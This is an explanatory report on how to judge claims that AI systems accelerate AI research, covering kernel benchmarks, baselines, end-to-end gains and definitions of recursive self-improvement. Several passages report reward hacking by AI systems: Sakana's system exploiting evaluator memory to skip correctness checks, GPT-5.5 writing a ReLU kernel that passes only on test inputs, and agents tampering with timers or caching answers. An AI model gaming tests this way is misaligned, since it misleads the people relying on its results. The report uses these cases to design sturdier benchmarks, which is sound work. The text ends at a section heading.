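# Evidence standards for claims that AI systems improve AI research

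## What is being claimed, and at which level

AI companies now use AI systems to write code, tune the software that runs on their chips, carry out experiments and sometimes propose them. The companies, outside evaluators and academic researchers all publish figures on how much this helps, but those figures measure very different things. Evidence standards are rules for deciding which conclusions each measurement supports.

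Three published claims show the range. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests pick out the best, had sped up a small program used in training its Gemini models by 23%. It also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The widest claim comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's Claude models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

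Any of these claims could be summarized as "AI speeds up AI", but they differ in how they can be checked. Timing is enough to check the 23% figure, while AI's contribution to the doubling depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

### How the parts fit together

A language model is a large collection of numbers, and running it consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are big tables of numbers. A **kernel** is a small program that carries out one such operation on an AI chip. Kernels for the same multiplication can differ in how they divide the matrices into pieces and in how long the chip waits for data from memory, so a better kernel gives the same answer in less time.

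Writing kernels suits AI systems well because a computer can check the work. In *Kernel-Smith* (2026), a language model receives a reference version of an operation and earlier attempts to speed it up, then proposes a new kernel. An evaluator compiles the kernel, checks its output, times it, and returns the error logs and timings for the next attempt.

A training run sets the model's numbers by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers a little at each step to reduce the model's errors. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips weeks or months. A **serving engine** then runs the trained model for users. It receives their requests, groups and schedules them, and calls the kernels that do the arithmetic. Training and serving can share a kernel, although they may use it on matrices of quite different shapes.

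Developers then test the finished model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real software project and a real bug report, and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. People still have to decide what to build next. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work behind a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). A faster kernel improves a small part of the engineering. It may free up computing time for more experiments, and those may lead to a better model, but each step can fail.

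### Four levels of gain

It helps to sort claims by the place where somebody measured the gain.

| Level | Usual units | Natural comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | Speedup (old time divided by new time) | The existing kernel, on the same chip and the same inputs |
| A running service or training run | Requests per second, delay, errors, chip-hours, cost | The same service or run without the change, under the same load |
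| General model capability | Points on a benchmark or index; length of task completed | A model built the same way without the change |
| The pace of research | Progress per year with AI help, divided by progress per year without it | The same laboratory in the same period, without AI help |

The existing version in such a comparison is the **baseline**, and the choice of baseline can matter as much as the new system does. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) defines speedup as T_eager / T_kernel, where T_eager is the time taken by PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, in its default "eager" mode, which executes operations one by one as the program reaches them. A speedup of 2 means the kernel takes half the time PyTorch takes by default, but it may still be no faster than a hand-tuned kernel already in production. A smaller problem is that percentages are easy to misread.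 A kernel that works 23% faster takes about 19% less time, while one that takes 23% less time works about 30% faster.

Gains in a live service need not involve speed. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. That is a large gain for customers who ran into those errors, but it does not show whether the next Claude model will be more capable.

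General capability is measured in less intuitive units. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The technologist Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch that a five-point gain on the ECI corresponds to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Neither measure can be used to tell which of the many changes between two models produced the gain.

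A comparison is hardest to find for claims about the pace of research, because no company has an identical counterpart working without AI. Analysts mostly use an earlier trend instead. Epoch AI, for example, tested whether recent scores had departed from a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward. A departure would show that progress has sped up, but the cause could just as easily be more computing power or a new training method as AI assistance.

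Measures of activity are easier to get, but they can differ widely. Naam cites internal OpenAI figures showing that researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per person and engineers shipped about 7 times as much code, while the number of experiments per researcher rose to 1.6 times its 2025 average. Even experiments are an input to research, and Naam cautions that running 1.6 times as many doesn't mean AI is improving 1.6 times as fast.

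### Scope

The **scope** of a measured gain is the set of systems, workloads, metric, baseline and period for which it was shown. METR's doubling, which The Indian Express quotes as growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), has a fairly exact scope. The systems are Anthropic's models, the metric is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the period starts in October 2025, and the baseline is the growth rate before then.

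Qualifiers are quickly lost when a figure is repeated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Further down, the article gives METR's actual estimate, which is that the company is improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast. Without that phrase, the estimate seems to include choosing goals and research directions, where Anthropic itself still sees large gaps in Claude's performance.

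Another figure in Anthropic's essay would mislead if quoted without its context. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The result is impressive, and it covers a whole training script rather than a single kernel, but the model being trained was small and the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. It would be false to say that Claude speeds up its own production training runs 52-fold.

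### Tests that mislead

A gain can also be an artifact of the test. Most AI systems that improve code or models propose a change, score it, and keep it if the score goes up. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when none of the changes help. If a system tries 99 useless changes on a noisy test and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, the *i*-th score, counting the starting score as the first, is the highest yet with probability 1/*i*. The expected number of "improvements" is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. The recorded score also rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the test's noise, although the system is no better than it was at the start.

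The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. In practice a loop usually reuses the same test items, which makes the errors correlated, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer the result as a reference point, not a bound on what real loops do. The result does show the value of a **held-out test**, one that played no part in choosing which changes to keep. In the example above, the average gain on a held-out test with unbiased scoring would be zero.

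Scores can be wrong because of noise or because of **reward hacking**, which is scoring well by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task. For example, a kernel could recognize the test inputs and return stored answers. Fresh inputs would expose that trick, but they don't help when the flaw is in the grader. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share that matched the correct answer stayed flat. Judges built on other model families accepted the same wrong answers. A held-out test therefore needs a grader that doesn't share the flaws of the one used to guide the search.

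### Products and processes

Even when a test result is sound, it could be evidence for either of two kinds of claim. A **product claim** is that the resulting system is better than the one before. A **process claim** is about how the improvement happened. Chen, Zhu and Zheng list several kinds of process claim: that gains accumulate from round to round, that they recur when somebody reruns the whole procedure from the start, that the improvement procedure has itself improved, and that the gains in the procedure are growing.

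These claims don't follow from one another. A procedure might produce a better system every time anybody runs it, even if some rounds within a run make no progress. An improvement procedure that never changes can produce repeatable gains that accumulate, and many useful systems work this way. The 23% speedup for AlphaEvolve's kernel is a product claim, and a good measurement fully supports it. The measurement can't establish whether AlphaEvolve would find another 23% next year, or whether the faster kernel helped make a better AlphaEvolve.

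Likewise, a faster pace of research does not by itself establish a feedback loop. If a laboratory's AI tools double its pace and then stop improving, it will keep working at twice the old speed without any feedback from one generation of tools to the next. That speedup would still matter a great deal.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term with no settled meaning. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects some sixty years of definitions of this and neighboring ideas. Most of the other terms in the collection appear once and never catch on.

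The programmer Simon Willison (2026) loosely defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". By that definition RSI is already here, since Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, and traces the sudden popularity of the term RSI to Anthropic's essay. According to the article, many observers object that engineers who direct and check coding agents are still a long way from having agents that manage the whole effort. Anthropic's essay likewise reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

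Several recent taxonomies distinguish types of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, separates a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. Naam lists five types, ranging from productivity gains for human researchers, through growing autonomy with diminishing returns, to a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. Naam sees real progress on the two lowest types and no clear evidence yet for the rest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. It distinguishes "bounded self-refinement", in which a system gets better against a fixed outside test, from open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly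 all of the papers are in the bounded category.

The taxonomies disagree partly because they track different properties. Clark's maximalist version is about autonomy and his prosaic version is about compounding, and either can occur without the other. Gains could compound while people still choose every research direction, and a fully autonomous system could run into diminishing returns and slow down, as in the middle of Naam's scale. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) emphasizes compounding. Each system must help build a next one that is more efficient at improving AI, either needing less work for a similar step forward or getting further on the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, is stricter in a different way, reserving the term for a system that understands its own workings and modifies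 them directly, which would exclude an AI that trains a successor whose workings it can't see.

Compounding seems the most useful property to insist on when weighing evidence. It means that AI improves AI, and the improved system is better at making further improvements. This is a claim about a process, and a rising benchmark score alone is not enough to support it.

### Why it matters which claim is true

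Forecasters need to know which claim is being made because each implies a different pace of progress. In a research note, METR (2026) says it studies the economics of RSI to predict future capabilities, and in particular whether to expect growth to accelerate. A one-time boost to research would make each later capability arrive sooner, while a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns would keep shortening the intervals between them.

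Safety commitments can also depend on the size of the effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also thought the public risk report understated the current acceleration, so not all errors in this area are exaggerations.

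Confusion over what RSI means would also affect rules about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* calls for oversight to protect against models capable of RSI, which it defines as a compounding loop. If a regulator used Willison's definition instead, the rule would cover the coding assistants that AI companies use every day, whereas under the definition in Anthropic's essay it would not yet cover anything.

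## Kernel benchmarks: how a speedup is measured

A computer can check a kernel automatically, but the test's designer chooses what to compare it with, which inputs to use and how much error to allow. These choices can determine whether the kernel counts as faster.

### One test, step by step

Many published results come from KernelBench or tests modeled on it. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 PyTorch tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model architectures. Each task has a reference program that defines the correct output and serves as the speed baseline.

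One task is to multiply a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The reference program does this with a single PyTorch call. A language model reads the program and writes a replacement kernel, typically in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors (GPUs). The matrices' dimensions, known as their shape, are the same in every test and only the numbers inside them change, so the model can tailor the kernel to that shape.

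The test program then compiles the replacement and runs both versions on five sets of random numbers. Each entry in this result is a sum of 131,072 products, and because computers round as they add, a kernel that adds in a different order gets a slightly different total. The test therefore accepts differences up to a set limit, called the tolerance. Five sets seem to be enough, because when Ouyang and colleagues tried 100 sets on a sample of 100 kernels, each kernel either passed on all of them or failed on all of them. But all the sets came from the same source of random numbers, so the check could not reveal a kernel that works only on numbers of that kind.

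In the last step, the test program does three untimed warm-up runs so that the chip's clock speed settles and its caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) fill. It then times 100 runs of each version and calculates the speedup from the two averages. Ouyang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the timings was consistently below 3% of the mean, so noise was a minor problem. Very small kernels are harder to time because launching them can take longer than the computation.

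### From single speedups to a score

To combine results from many tasks, Ouyang and colleagues introduced fast_p, the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline:

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1[kernel i is correct and speedup_i > p]

N is the number of tasks, and the bracketed term equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Here are invented results for five tasks:

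| Task | Baseline (ms) | New kernel (ms) | Speedup | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Yes |
| C | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.8 | Yes |
| D | 4.0 | 0.1 | 40 | No |
| E | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Yes |

Four of the five kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 80%. D is incorrect, so it doesn't count at any threshold, however fast it is. Kernels A, B and E also beat the baseline, so fast_1 is 60%. Only E is more than twice as fast as the baseline, so fast_2 is 20%. A is exactly twice as fast, which is not enough to count toward fast_2.

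Since fast_p doesn't show how large the typical gain is, many papers also report a geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving of speed cancel out. For the four correct kernels, it is (2.0 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 3.0)^(1/4), or about 1.55. A single undetected error can raise this mean more than all the real speedups combined. If D's error went undetected, fast_1 would rise from 60% to 80%, but the geometric mean would nearly double, to 2.97.

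### Weak baselines and convenient inputs

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven models after changing two things about KernelBench, the first of which was the baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices at full precision. Recent Nvidia chips can multiply them much faster on special circuits called Tensor Cores if they first round the inputs to a shorter format, TF32, which a PyTorch user can turn on with one line of code. If the baseline leaves TF32 off, a kernel that merely calls Nvidia's own library with TF32 on looks like a large improvement.

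The second change was to the inputs. The standard test used random numbers between 0 and 1, so none were negative. One of the tasks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returns the input unchanged if it has the shape used in the test. The kernel passed, with a speedup of 374x. Zhang and colleagues added hidden inputs in which they tripled the original numbers, divided them by 100 or flipped their signs. Flipping the signs exposes the trick, but testing other shapes would not have, because the kernel computes ReLU correctly on those.

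Together, the stronger baseline and the hidden inputs cut GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, and no other model averaged above 1 either. The baseline had the larger effect. On sequences of operations, it alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it to 0.85.

These models can still write useful kernels. GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 53% of the tasks, and an engineer could keep PyTorch's version for the others. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit format common in current language models, for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. In that test, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on sequences of operations. However, PyTorch also has a compiler that merges operations automatically, which Zhang and colleagues expect would be harder to beat on the longer tasks. *FastKernels* (2026) sets a more practical standard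 by comparing new kernels with the ones that leading serving engines already include.

### Loose tolerances and borrowed code

The tolerance has to suit the size of the correct outputs. If they are all below 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that writes only zeros will pass. Zhang and colleagues removed three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. A loose tolerance also lets a kernel pass when it calculates at lower precision than the task specifies, and the time saved is then counted as an optimization. *The FM Agent* (2025), which reports KernelBench results for an AI optimization system, tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to reflect the demands of production, and raised the number of warm-up runs to 32.

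Another problem is that the code being timed may not be new. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, reports that models sometimes call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never use it. Calling a better library routine is useful to someone who just wants a faster program, but it is no evidence that an AI system can write better kernels than human experts, since human experts wrote the library.

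### Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer"

The best-known failure of a kernel test involved a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system translates PyTorch operations into CUDA and then improves them over many rounds, using fast, correct kernels from earlier rounds as examples. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those 186 and speedups of 50 or more for a few operations. The median over all 250 tasks, including the failures, was 1.34.

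Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm the claimed speedups. Within days Sakana issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then said that preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level" than to the advertised 100-fold, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by Techmeme.

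The system cheated without being told to, because it kept whatever scored well. The Stanford group describes one way a kernel that does nothing can pass: the test program looks for its output in memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier run.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes robust-kbench, a stricter test that Sakana's researchers followed up with in September 2025. They first ran a newer version of their system on KernelBench's 200 shorter tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they left out the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49x. Some of the kernels that had wrongly passed showed fake speedups of 50x to 120x.

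The new test checks each kernel on several shapes and starting conditions. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust a model's numbers. The system's best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, but gains in the backward pass were smaller. Kernels for layer normalization, a routine rescaling step, lost speed on shapes not used during optimization, while those for a more complex block of an image model kept their advantage.

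### FlashInfer-Bench and real requests

A serving engine handles requests that vary in length and arrive in changing combinations, which random numbers in a fixed shape represent poorly. For *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) therefore ran three openly available models in the serving engine SGLang on a collection of user prompts and recorded the inputs to each kernel. This gave them 1,600 workloads for 41 kernel specifications. Their baseline was mostly FlashInfer, an expert-tuned library for serving language models.

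Xing and colleagues also wrote different correctness rules for different kinds of operation. For exact operations, such as ordinary matrix multiplication, every output must satisfy |new − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|, where *a* is a fixed allowance and *r* makes the allowance grow with the size of the reference value. Low-precision kernels produce some larger errors even when they work properly, but loosening the tolerance for every output would let real mistakes through. Their rule therefore requires only a set share of outputs, for example 95%, to meet the strict bound.

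Random operations need another approach because two correct runs can give different answers, as when a language model picks its next word by weighted chance. The test program runs the kernel many times and measures how far the observed frequencies are from the correct probabilities, using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). If two words should each come up half the time and the kernel picks them 60% and 40% of the time, the distance is 0.1. A kernel also fails if it ever picks a word that the settings rule out.

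To prevent tricks like the one in Sakana's case, the test program can run each kernel in a separate process and end that process afterwards, so that no answers remain in memory for another kernel to read.

The models that Xing and colleagues tested date from 2025, and they did poorly by today's standards. GPT-5 produced correct results in 83.9% of cases, OpenAI's o3 in 71.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 48.8%. The kernels for attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones, ran at less than half the baseline's speed on more than half of the workloads. The models' kernels came close to expert level on a simple normalization step, where memory speed limits performance and clever code makes little difference. They also did well on matrix multiplication in CUDA, but some of those kernels just called Nvidia's library. When Xing and colleagues told GPT-5 which techniques experts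 use for attention, none of its ten attempts produced a correct kernel that used them.

### Distance from the hardware limit

Software baselines improve, so a speedup of 2 over this year's PyTorch may be worth less next year. Nvidia researchers proposed a target that doesn't move. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and estimated the least time that Nvidia's B200 chip could need for each:

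T_limit = max(arithmetic operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ peak memory speed)

The chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the limit. If T_b is the baseline's time and T_k the new kernel's, the score is:

S = (T_b − T_limit) / [(T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67.

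Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit, because the PyTorch version was so slow. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that computes the limits, reports that PyTorch's default mode takes on average 4.3 times as long as the limit on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times as long on its full architectures. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, since the calculation assumes that operations merge perfectly.

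The limit also helps detect cheating. A kernel that beats it has probably skipped some of the work, and Lin and colleagues treat any such result as a reason for an audit. Their test program also locks the chip's clock speed, empties a cache before every timed run and supplies fresh copies of the inputs. They rejected 14.5% of the submissions from their own AI agents for reward hacking. The most common trick was to calculate at lower precision and convert the result back. Other submissions replaced the function that measures time, moved work where the timer didn't register it, or saved an answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing.

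### How strong kernel agents are now

After those rejections, the agents' kernels had a median SOL-ExecBench score of 0.732 with PyTorch as the baseline. By the formula above, the median kernel closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the hardware limit. This is a strong result, especially because the agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Lin and colleagues plan to make these kernels the new baseline, so a score of 0.5 in a later release will mean matching an AI agent. Scores from different releases therefore won't be comparable.

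Agents have also done well against outside competition. At a contest held with the MLSys 2026 conference, teams submitted 245 entries for serving kernels on Nvidia's latest chips. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that kernels from fully autonomous agents took a first and a third place. In one of the two categories the team entered, its autonomous entry beat its second-placed entry, for which people had suggested what to try next. No human wrote or edited kernel code in any of the three entries. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A ranking compares an entry with its rivals and doesn't measure how much faster it is than the kernels in use. Even so, less than a year earlier GPT-5 had been unable to write working code for the standard attention techniques.

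The same model, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.88 in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the set-ups differed. Zhang and colleagues gave each model five independent attempts with no feedback and kept the fastest correct kernel, whereas the contest agents could measure a kernel, find out what was slowing it down, change the code and measure again. The first set-up tests what a model can write unaided, while the second is closer to how a company would use it. Both results date from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

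### What a sound result supports

A sound kernel result supports a claim only about the operation, input shapes, chip and baseline tested. Results can change when these conditions do. Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's kernels for sequences of operations beat PyTorch on 36% of tasks on one Nvidia chip and 47% on another. Sakana's normalization kernels lost speed on new shapes, and GPT-5.5's average on sequences went from 0.85 to 1.63 when the number format changed.

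On an Nvidia H200, at KernelBench's fixed shapes and in 32-bit format, GPT-5.5's fastest correct kernel from five unaided attempts ran on average at 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch's default mode with TF32 switched on. An accurate summary of this main finding needs those conditions, because "AI-written kernels are slower than PyTorch" would be wrong for BF16, and the original figure of 1.43 was right only for a baseline that few engineers would choose.

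Even the long version covers only speed. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use. A kernel that runs faster in isolation can still crash a server with no spare memory.

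## From a faster kernel to a faster model server

A model server runs many operations, so making one of them several times faster may barely change how long users wait. They notice the **end-to-end speedup**, which is how much faster the whole job runs.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes time T, and one operation accounts for a share f of that time. The operation takes fT and everything else takes (1 − f)T. If a new kernel makes the operation s times faster, the job takes (1 − f)T + fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

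end-to-end speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If a kernel takes 10% of a job's running time and becomes 6.6 times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.09 times faster (1/(0.9 + 0.1/6.6)). Even if the kernel took no time at all, the job would be only about 1.11 times faster (1/0.9).

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports realistic values of f, based on 1,303 profiles from Alibaba's production clusters, which contain more than 10,000 AI chips. Of the chip time spent on the 30 operations in the paper's benchmark, the main attention operation took 36.1% and RMSNorm, a simple rescaling step, took 2.5%. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of attention would make the 30 operations together 1.22 times faster, while reducing RMSNorm's time to zero would make them less than 1.03 times faster. The effect on a user's request would be somewhat smaller,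 because a request also spends time outside these operations.

The formula also works in reverse, to estimate an operation's share of the total time from the overall speedup. Two kernels from *Kernel-Smith* are now part of open-source serving engines. The first, in SGLang, prepares the bookkeeping data that attention needs for each new token. It ran 4.78 times as fast as the code it replaced, but in 24 tests of the whole engine the median reduction in latency (the time a request takes) was about 0.5%. That implies the operation took only about 0.7% of the total time. The second, in LMDeploy, selects which of a model's specialized sub-networks ("experts") process each token. It was only 1.36 times as fast as before, but it improved the server more, raising throughput by 1.85% to 3.00%, which implies a share of roughly 7% to 11%.

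Gains this small are hard to measure. In one pair of SGLang tests that differed only in request length, the new kernel made the shorter requests 0.35% slower and the longer ones 1.75% faster. Most of that difference is probably noise. The overall result is more convincing because latency fell in 23 of the 24 tests.

### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that operations run one after another and that a kernel performs the same in the server as it did in the test. On real servers, some operations overlap. For example, a chip can calculate while it exchanges data with other chips, and speeding up whichever task finishes first saves no time. The faster kernel may also slow the exchange, so a kernel that is 1.5 times faster on one chip can slow down a model that runs on several.

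Memory access can also reverse a kernel's speed gain. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel for one layer of an image model that was much faster in isolation but made the full model slower. In the isolated test, the kernel had to fetch its inputs from the chip's main memory, and the new version did this more efficiently. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the cache. The old kernel was already fast with cached inputs, so the new one lost its advantage.

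Zeng and colleagues describe two other problems that an isolated test can miss. A kernel may read slightly past the end of its data. This does no harm if the neighboring memory is accessible, but it crashes a full model that arranges its memory differently. A kernel may also help in only one phase of a language model's work. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then writes its answer one token at a time (decode), and an attention kernel designed for prefill may not help with decode.

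Their remedy is to test each promising kernel in the real model and keep it only if the whole job gets faster. With this method, ten language models ran on average 3.91 times as fast on Nvidia's A100 chip and 6.98 times as fast on the newer H100. However, the baseline was PyTorch's default mode, and the averages include a small model of an unusual design that became almost 33 times faster. The four conventional models ran 1.9 to 3.8 times as fast on the H100. The AI-written attention kernels were competitive with expert-written ones in some settings and slower in others.

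A server also loses time between kernels, while its CPU schedules requests and launches the next operation. *MPK* (2025) describes a compiler that merges a model's operations into one kernel, which also handles scheduling. On an A100, this cut the time per token for an 8-billion-parameter model from 14.5 milliseconds to 12.5. Tests of individual kernels would not have revealed that gain. In *VibeServe* (2026), AI agents working on SGLang merged kernels in pairs, and each merger raised throughput by 6–7%. A larger merger, covering the expert sub-networks and the step that selects them, added 13%. Other ambitious changes that agents first tried in small benchmarks did not make the full system faster.

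### FastKernels: putting the kernels into whole models

*FastKernels*, from researchers at Snowflake and several universities, is the largest test of how kernel gains carry over. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model architectures, including language models, image generators, a protein-structure model and a robot controller. The tasks consist of 108 single operations, 155 fused operators (several operations combined), 74 complete layers or blocks, and the 47 whole models. The larger tasks use the smaller ones, so a new kernel for a single operation also runs inside every layer that contains it. The baselines are production kernels.

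The five agents used a total of 6,900 agent-hours. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, are general coding agents. KDA and AKO are harnesses, programs that organize a coding agent's work, and both use Claude Opus 5. Dr. Kernel is a much smaller model trained specifically to write kernels. Because of the cost, the researchers scored the agents on 11 of the 47 models, using Nvidia B200 chips. The agents worked on 132 operations and layers, and the Claude-based agents typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each.

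An agent's "winners" were the kernels it wrote that gave correct results and ran at least as fast as the production version. The researchers put each agent's winners into the 11 models and ran real requests. If a model crashed or its output was badly wrong, they removed the kernel responsible and tried again. The table shows the results for kernels that the agents wrote independently of one another. The first three columns give the kernels' average speedups in isolation, and the rest describe the whole models after any removals.

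| Agent | Single operations | Fused operators | Layers | Whole models | Models that worked | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 1.64 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 1.13 | 11 of 11 | 1.11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 9 of 11 | 0.63 |
| AKO | 1.84 | 3.35 | 6.48 | 1.15 | 7 of 11 | 0.42 |
| Claude Code | 1.81 | 2.66 | 4.74 | 1.09 | 6 of 11 | 0.35 |
| Codex | 1.62 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 0.96 | 5 of 11 | 0.11 |

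The agents also produced a second set, in which they rewrote the fused operators and layers to run on top of their own finished lower-level kernels. Across both sets, the four stronger agents' average speedups were 1.6 to 6.6 times for kernels but at most 1.25 times for whole models. An image-recognition model gained the most, running up to 2.2 times as fast. The speed of serving large language models stayed within 6% of the speed with the production kernels.

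Amdahl's law suggests one reason the gains shrank so much. The averages in the table weight every operation equally, but a server spends most of its time on a few operations that experts have already tuned heavily. A 2.66-fold speedup applied to 9% of the running time would give an end-to-end gain of 6%.

A gain of 6% is still worth having for a company with a large computing bill. But over 127 days in 2026, updates to the serving engine vLLM raised throughput on the B200 by 7% for the median model tested. A kernel that beats the production version by 6% may therefore have a better version to beat within a few months.

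### Why kernels failed when combined

The researchers tried 110 times to install a full set of winning kernels, using two sets from each of five agents for each of 11 models. Only 22 of the installations ran correctly without changes, even though every kernel had passed its own test.

The researchers identified the cause in 245 cases where they had to remove a kernel from a model. In 127 of them, the kernel crashed while the model was running, often on an input size that the kernel test had never produced. The test could cover only a small part of what happens in a real server. The researchers recorded 12.4 million calls to operations and layers while running the 11 models. About 87,700 of these calls were distinct, and the kernel tests used 582 of those.

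Another 84 removals involved PyTorch's compiler, which production software uses. Some new kernels called outside code that the compiler couldn't analyze. Others assumed a fixed batch size (the number of requests processed together), although a server's batch size changes constantly. In 27 cases the kernel ran but gave wrong results, and the remaining seven kernels hung or failed to load. Some sets of kernels passed every test of the kernels themselves but still ruined a model's output, including one image generator that produced only textures.

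New kernels could also interfere with one another before they reached a full model. Of the 71 layers on which agents had beaten the production version, 26 stopped giving correct results when the agent's own lower-level kernels replaced the production ones inside them. Small numerical errors that were acceptable in each kernel separately may have added up. One block of the image-recognition model also slowed from 30.3 times the production speed to 7.2 times. The agents avoided much of this when they rewrote their layers on top of their own lower-level kernels. They then produced 80 correct layers that beat the production version, compared with 45 when they combined kernels written separately.

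### Why Claude Code fell behind KDA

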